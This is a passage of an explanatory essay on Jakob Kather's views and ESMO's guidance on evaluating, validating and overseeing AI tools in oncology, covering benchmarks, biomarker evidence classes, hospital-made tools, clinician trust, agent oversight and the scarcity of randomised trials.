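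The same model could still be useful at hospital B if doctors used it to decide who needs a laboratory test. They would order 235 tests instead of 1,000 and miss five patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the test costs and what happens to the five missed patients.

Real differences between groups of patients can be just as large. In the Dresden study's test data, about 10 percent of the bowel cancer patients in DACHS had microsatellite instability, compared with 23 percent in CPTAC.

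### What benchmarks are good for

Developers have released so many pathology models that nobody could try them all on patients. In *THUNDER*, Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers need benchmarks to keep track of them. Benchmarks also cost much less than trials, which are rare. Kather's group used stored slides to train 2,945 small models for its comparison, without putting any patient at risk.

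Other researchers can repeat a benchmark or add new models to it. *THUNDER*, for instance, comes with public code. *A clinical benchmark of public self-supervised pathology foundation models* uses slides collected from routine care at three medical centres and provides an automated system that lets outside teams test their own models on them.

A bad benchmark score is often more informative than a good one, which is only a reason to test a model further. CONCH was significantly better than PLIP in 16 of 29 tasks and significantly worse in none, so a hospital choosing between the two for similar work can drop PLIP without running a trial.

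Researchers can also use benchmarks to look for things that models cannot do, which is what Kather asked for in the press release. The PathoROB benchmark exposed a weakness that ordinary scores can hide.

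## What evidence and oversight he wants before AI is used in cancer care

Kather set out his conditions most fully in a September 2024 article for ESMO's news outlet. He first warned that an AI system that learns from unrepresentative, faulty or incomplete records will reproduce their bias and treat some groups of patients unfairly. He preferred to use data that hospitals already collect for every patient, such as reports and images, because experimental data are too expensive and exist for only a few patients.

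He treated approval and evidence as separate requirements. Most AI tools in academic papers are not approved medical devices. They have to comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and they also need clinical evidence that they are effective and their output is correct. He conceded that accuracy and clinical relevance are "sometimes difficult to prove".

Kather also asked researchers to start designing trials for AI tools that use several kinds of data. Most current tools do one job with one kind, such as reading X-rays, but oncologists combine several kinds before prescribing treatment, and newer AI tools can do the same. He considered existing law inadequate for AI that personalises a therapy and wanted regulators to adapt as quickly as developers produce new tools. He did not explain how regulators could move that fast and still demand good evidence.

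On chatbots, he was content to start with existing laws. In a 2024 paper, summarised in EKFZ for Digital Health's *Safe use of large language models in medicine*, he, Oscar Freyer, Isabella Wiest and Stephen Gilbert argued that an application giving laypeople specific advice on diagnosis or treatment is a medical device under both EU and US law. Some companies were selling such products without approval, and the researchers said the authorities should enforce the rules.

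### ELCAP and a patient's question about a symptom

Kather's ELCAP panel had 20 experts in fields such as oncology, AI, statistics and ethics, and also included the patient perspective. According to *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), they reviewed the literature and used a Delphi process between November 2024 and February 2025. In a Delphi process, experts vote on draft statements, see how the group voted, and vote again on revised versions until enough of them agree. This process doesn't test whether following the experts' advice helps patients.

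The panel agreed on 23 statements and sorted language models by who uses them: patients, clinicians, or the hospital itself, where the model runs in the background. To see why the user matters, suppose a woman who had chemotherapy nine days ago tells her hospital's chatbot that she feels tired and shivery, and asks if this is normal. Shivering can be a sign of fever, and at this stage of treatment a fever can mean a dangerous infection. But she hasn't mentioned her temperature or the date of her last treatment, and the chatbot could reassure her because tiredness is common after chemotherapy.

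The panel wants patient-facing systems like her chatbot to complement clinical care, protect patients' data, and operate within a supervised pathway with explicit escalation (ESMO, 2025). The hospital would need to decide beforehand which symptoms make the chatbot alert a nurse, and have a nurse available to respond.

If the nurse asks a decision-support program what to do next, she is using a clinician-facing system. The panel requires formal validation of these systems, openness about their limitations, and a human accountable for the decision. A background system might also be checking the woman's records for abnormal blood results. The hospital should test it before switching it on, monitor it for bias and changes in performance, and validate it again whenever processes or data sources change. Staff should also know it is running.

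The panel took the problem of missing information seriously. In ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology*, co-author Miriam Koopman warned that patients who ask partial or unclear questions may get misleading answers. A randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues supports her. Language models working alone identified the medical condition in 94.9 percent of test scenarios, but fewer than 34.5 percent of the people using them did, as Rudzicz (2026) reports in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*. The participants were members of the public working through scenarios, not cancer patients, but the gap is still a good reason to have a nurse back up the chatbot.

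ELCAP offers much less to patients who ask ordinary ChatGPT at home, outside any supervised pathway. Koopman said that many patients already use chatbots this way and that it is not yet clear how to guide them. Kather and his co-authors had pointed to regulators in 2024 but acknowledged legal ambiguities. General-purpose chatbots are also harder to classify than an app built for one medical task.

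### EBAI and the evidence for biomarkers

The demands are more exact for AI-based biomarkers. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, by Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, draws on four rounds of anonymous voting by 37 experts, the last after peer review. Consensus required at least 75 percent agreement. The panel classified biomarkers by what the AI does and how far it departs from existing tests.

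| Class | What the AI does | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Measures a known biomarker from the material a person would use | Estimating the share of tumour cells that stain for the protein PD-L1 | Agreement with at least two experts who see neither the AI's results nor each other's |
| B | Infers a known biomarker from different data | Predicting microsatellite instability from an ordinary tissue slide | Comparison with the standard test, using existing patient or trial data |
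| C1 | Uses a new pattern to predict the course of the disease | Estimating the risk that a cancer returns | Comparison with prognostic markers already in use, on existing data |
| C2 | Uses a new pattern to predict whether a treatment will help | Predicting who benefits from immunotherapy | Comparison between treatment groups or with a validated predictive marker; for a new treatment, also a prospective trial |

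C2 biomarkers face the strictest requirement because they are easy to misread. A tissue pattern that seems to show who should get a new drug may only identify people with milder disease, and researchers can't tell which unless they compare patients on both the new and old treatments. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with the pattern survive two years on the new drug, against 50 of 100 without it. If 80 of 100 patients with the pattern also survive two years on the old treatment, the pattern only identifies milder disease. Aldea and colleagues give the ArteraAI Prostate Test as an example of a biomarker that met the requirement. In data from a randomised trial, short-term hormone treatment significantly reduced distant metastases only in the men identified by the test.

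Some requirements apply to every class of biomarker. Developers must test a biomarker on an independent group of patients and report several measures of performance, including calibration, which AUROC does not measure. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent have the event. Results must be consistent across scanners and laboratory methods, and doctors may not use a biomarker validated in one cancer for another without new evidence. After adoption, hospitals should monitor the biomarker automatically and investigate if its performance drops.

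Like Kather in 2024, Aldea and colleagues consider regulatory clearance necessary but not sufficient. They note that more than 40 percent of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked clinical validation data in 2024. A hospital that relied on approval alone could therefore buy a tool without knowing how well it works on patients.

The panel was more lenient on bias than Kather's article might suggest. It recommended but did not require checking whether a biomarker is fair to different groups within the same set of patients. It did require developers to show that a biomarker works across the populations it is meant for. This requirement should reveal some unfair biomarkers, but a good average can hide poor results in a small minority.

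Kather has the most experience with Class B, which includes the kind of tool he helped develop in 2019. The panel mainly sees these tools as a way to decide who needs a laboratory test. Negative results need confirmation by the standard test unless developers have shown that the AI is at least as good. Even if a tool were accurate enough to replace the laboratory test, 28.6 percent of the experts would recommend a confirmatory test before treatment. Most of the panel also favoured a silent trial, in which the AI runs on current patients without affecting their care, but too few agreed to make this a requirement.

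For a class B tool that replaces the laboratory test, the panel also asks for evidence from past patients' clinical data. It expects this requirement to last one or two years, until oncologists are more comfortable with treatment decisions based on image analysis alone. Greater comfort is a weak reason to drop the requirement, because doctors can get used to a test without anyone learning more about whether it works.

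Kather presumably supports both documents as a whole, but voting was anonymous, so the results don't show where he stood on any single point. The sorting by user, the escalation rules and the evidence for each class come from the panels, while the call for trials of tools with several inputs is his own. EBAI treats biomarkers as single-purpose tools and recommends that developers validate them that way.

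### Tools that hospitals make themselves

In 2024 Kather wrote that academic tools must go through approval, but a year later he co-wrote a paper in favor of letting hospitals use some of them without it. *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* (Calderaro, Morement and colleagues, 2025) argues that many useful tools will never attract a company willing to pay for approval. Laboratories have long made their own "homebrew" tests, which they validate locally and use under a pathologist's responsibility. The paper proposes treating AI the same way and notes that EU and US rules already allow this under certain conditions.

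This exception loosens his demand for device approval, because a hospital could use an unapproved model that a company would not be allowed to sell. Homebrew tools are still subject to the law, however. Aldea and colleagues, who make the same exception, note that EU device regulations also cover tests that laboratories make for their own use.

Evidence is still needed, and in one respect local validation is better than approval. The hospital tests the model on its own patients, and if no other hospital uses the model, its failure elsewhere would do no harm. But a single hospital may have too few patients for the test. In an example from Aldea and colleagues, researchers need 2,750 patients, 550 of whom have the event, to estimate an AUROC to within about 0.05 either way. Few laboratories could collect that many for a rare biomarker. The pathologists who built the tool may also be the ones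 who evaluate it.

The homebrew proposal doesn't obviously serve Kather's business interests, because free hospital-made tools could compete with commercial ones. But it suits academic groups like his, which produce many models that no company picks up.

### Willingness and trust

In 2024 Kather wrote that research cannot reach the clinic without the trust of patients and professionals. He thought the oncology community was generally positive about AI, but that sceptics remained. The sceptics included professionals with a limited understanding of the technology, and patients who worried about accuracy, cyber security and decisions made without human compassion.

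Kather was more confident after ELCAP and EBAI came out. In *Shaping the use of AI in oncology*, a second signed article for the same outlet, he wrote that oncologists' initial reluctance was "now largely behind us". ESMO was receiving many requests from oncologists who wanted to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and he concluded that education was essential.

People who write to ESMO about AI are already interested in it, so their requests are weak evidence about oncologists in general. By contrast, in EBAI, which he co-wrote, Aldea and colleagues call the uptake of authorised AI biomarkers "disappointingly slow" and list a lack of confidence among the likely causes. Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different tools, since an oncologist may happily let a chatbot draft a letter but refuse to choose a drug based on an algorithm's reading of a slide.

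Trust in a tool is warranted only if the tool is right often enough for the task and users have some idea of when it is likely to be wrong. Willingness to use the tool does not show this. Kather linked professionals' scepticism to limited understanding, but limited understanding can just as easily make people too trusting. Patients are reasonable to worry about accuracy if nobody can show them evidence of it.

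Too little trust is also a problem. Rudzicz describes a 2025 study in which AI assistance made 23 of 24 clinicians more accurate at diagnosing macular degeneration, an eye disease. But clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI alone, presumably because they sometimes overruled it when it was right. Education could help with both problems if it taught doctors how often a particular tool fails and on which patients. A course that only taught them to write better prompts could make them more willing to use AI without making them better at judging it.

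### Keeping control of agents

The ASCO Post's *ESMO Publishes Guidance on Large Language Model Use for Oncology Practice* notes that ELCAP does not cover agents, which Kather expects will need separate guidance. In the later ESMO article, he reported that ESMO's task forces were working on new recommendations. He described most current tools as passive because doctors ask a question and decide what to do with the answer. As systems become more autonomous, he wrote, "we must ensure that we remain in control", with patient preferences and medical evidence still guiding decisions.

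He did not define control, which could mean several things. An agent might notice a rising tumour marker, order a scan and draft a change of treatment. If a doctor has to approve every step, she is formally in control, but at the end of a long clinic she may approve forty requests without reading them properly. If she approves only the change of treatment, she has less to read, but the agent has already chosen which tests she will see. ESMO's new guidance will need to specify which steps require a person and how much time that person should have.

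EBAI's discussion of ethics offers one possible minimum for oversight. Aldea and colleagues cite the German Medical Association's ethics committee, which wants patients to give explicit consent when AI replaces a doctor's judgement, unless a clinician checks the output for plausibility. Such a check would catch absurd advice, but it is much less useful with a good language model, because the model's mistakes usually sound plausible.

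On LinkedIn, in *AI Agents in Cancer Research and Oncology*, Kather listed validation, regulation, workflow integration and automation bias as unsolved problems. Automation bias is a particular problem for his position because nearly every safeguard in ELCAP depends on a person noticing that the machine is wrong.

### Slow trials and fast models

Trials can take years, while AI companies replace their models within months. By the time a trial's results come out, hospitals may no longer be able to buy the version it tested. Kather wrote in the same LinkedIn post that parts of his group's review of agents were already outdated when it was published.

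Kather proposes writing principles that stay valid for one or two generations of AI models. This works for general rules. The ELCAP panel finished its work in February 2025 and published it that October, and its advice to validate a tool before using it was still sound. But AI agents already fell outside the guidance when it came out. Durable principles also don't cover what a hospital should do when its supplier replaces the model mid-contract.

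In EBAI, Aldea and colleagues want developers to at least compare each updated biomarker with the previous version on past cases. For a tool that reads slides, this can be quick because the slides and the answers are already on file. The comparison is less useful for a symptom chatbot, since old conversations can't show how patients would respond to the new version's questions.

Trial results may also stay useful for longer than the models tested. In *AI for Healthcare*, Reiter compares studies of AI scribes, which write up doctors' consultations. A 2022 study found that a scribe cut the time spent on reports by 9 percent. In 2025, after language models had improved greatly, another study found a saving of 9.5 percent for the best scribe it tested. Reiter thinks this is because doctors still have to check the reports carefully. The studies took place in different settings, so the comparison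 is rough, but it suggests that a trial can remain informative after its model is obsolete if the tool's benefit is limited mainly by how people work with it.

Trials of medical AI are possible. Rudzicz cites a 2024 review that found 86 randomised trials of AI of all kinds in clinical practice, 81 percent of which had a positive main result. Most were single-centre trials, and researchers may have left some disappointing trials unpublished.

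There is far less evidence for language models. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those, about 0.4 percent of all the studies, were prospective randomised trials. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30. The count doesn't include studies published since. It also covers all of medicine, so there may be even fewer trials in cancer care.

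ESMO's guidance therefore goes beyond the evidence in some respects. That matters little where the panels tell hospitals to test a tool first, because a lack of trials is a reason to test. It matters more where they present supervision as a safeguard. Trials, rather than a vote among experts, are needed to establish whether a nurse supervising a chatbot, or a doctor approving an AI's suggestions, catches enough of the dangerous mistakes.
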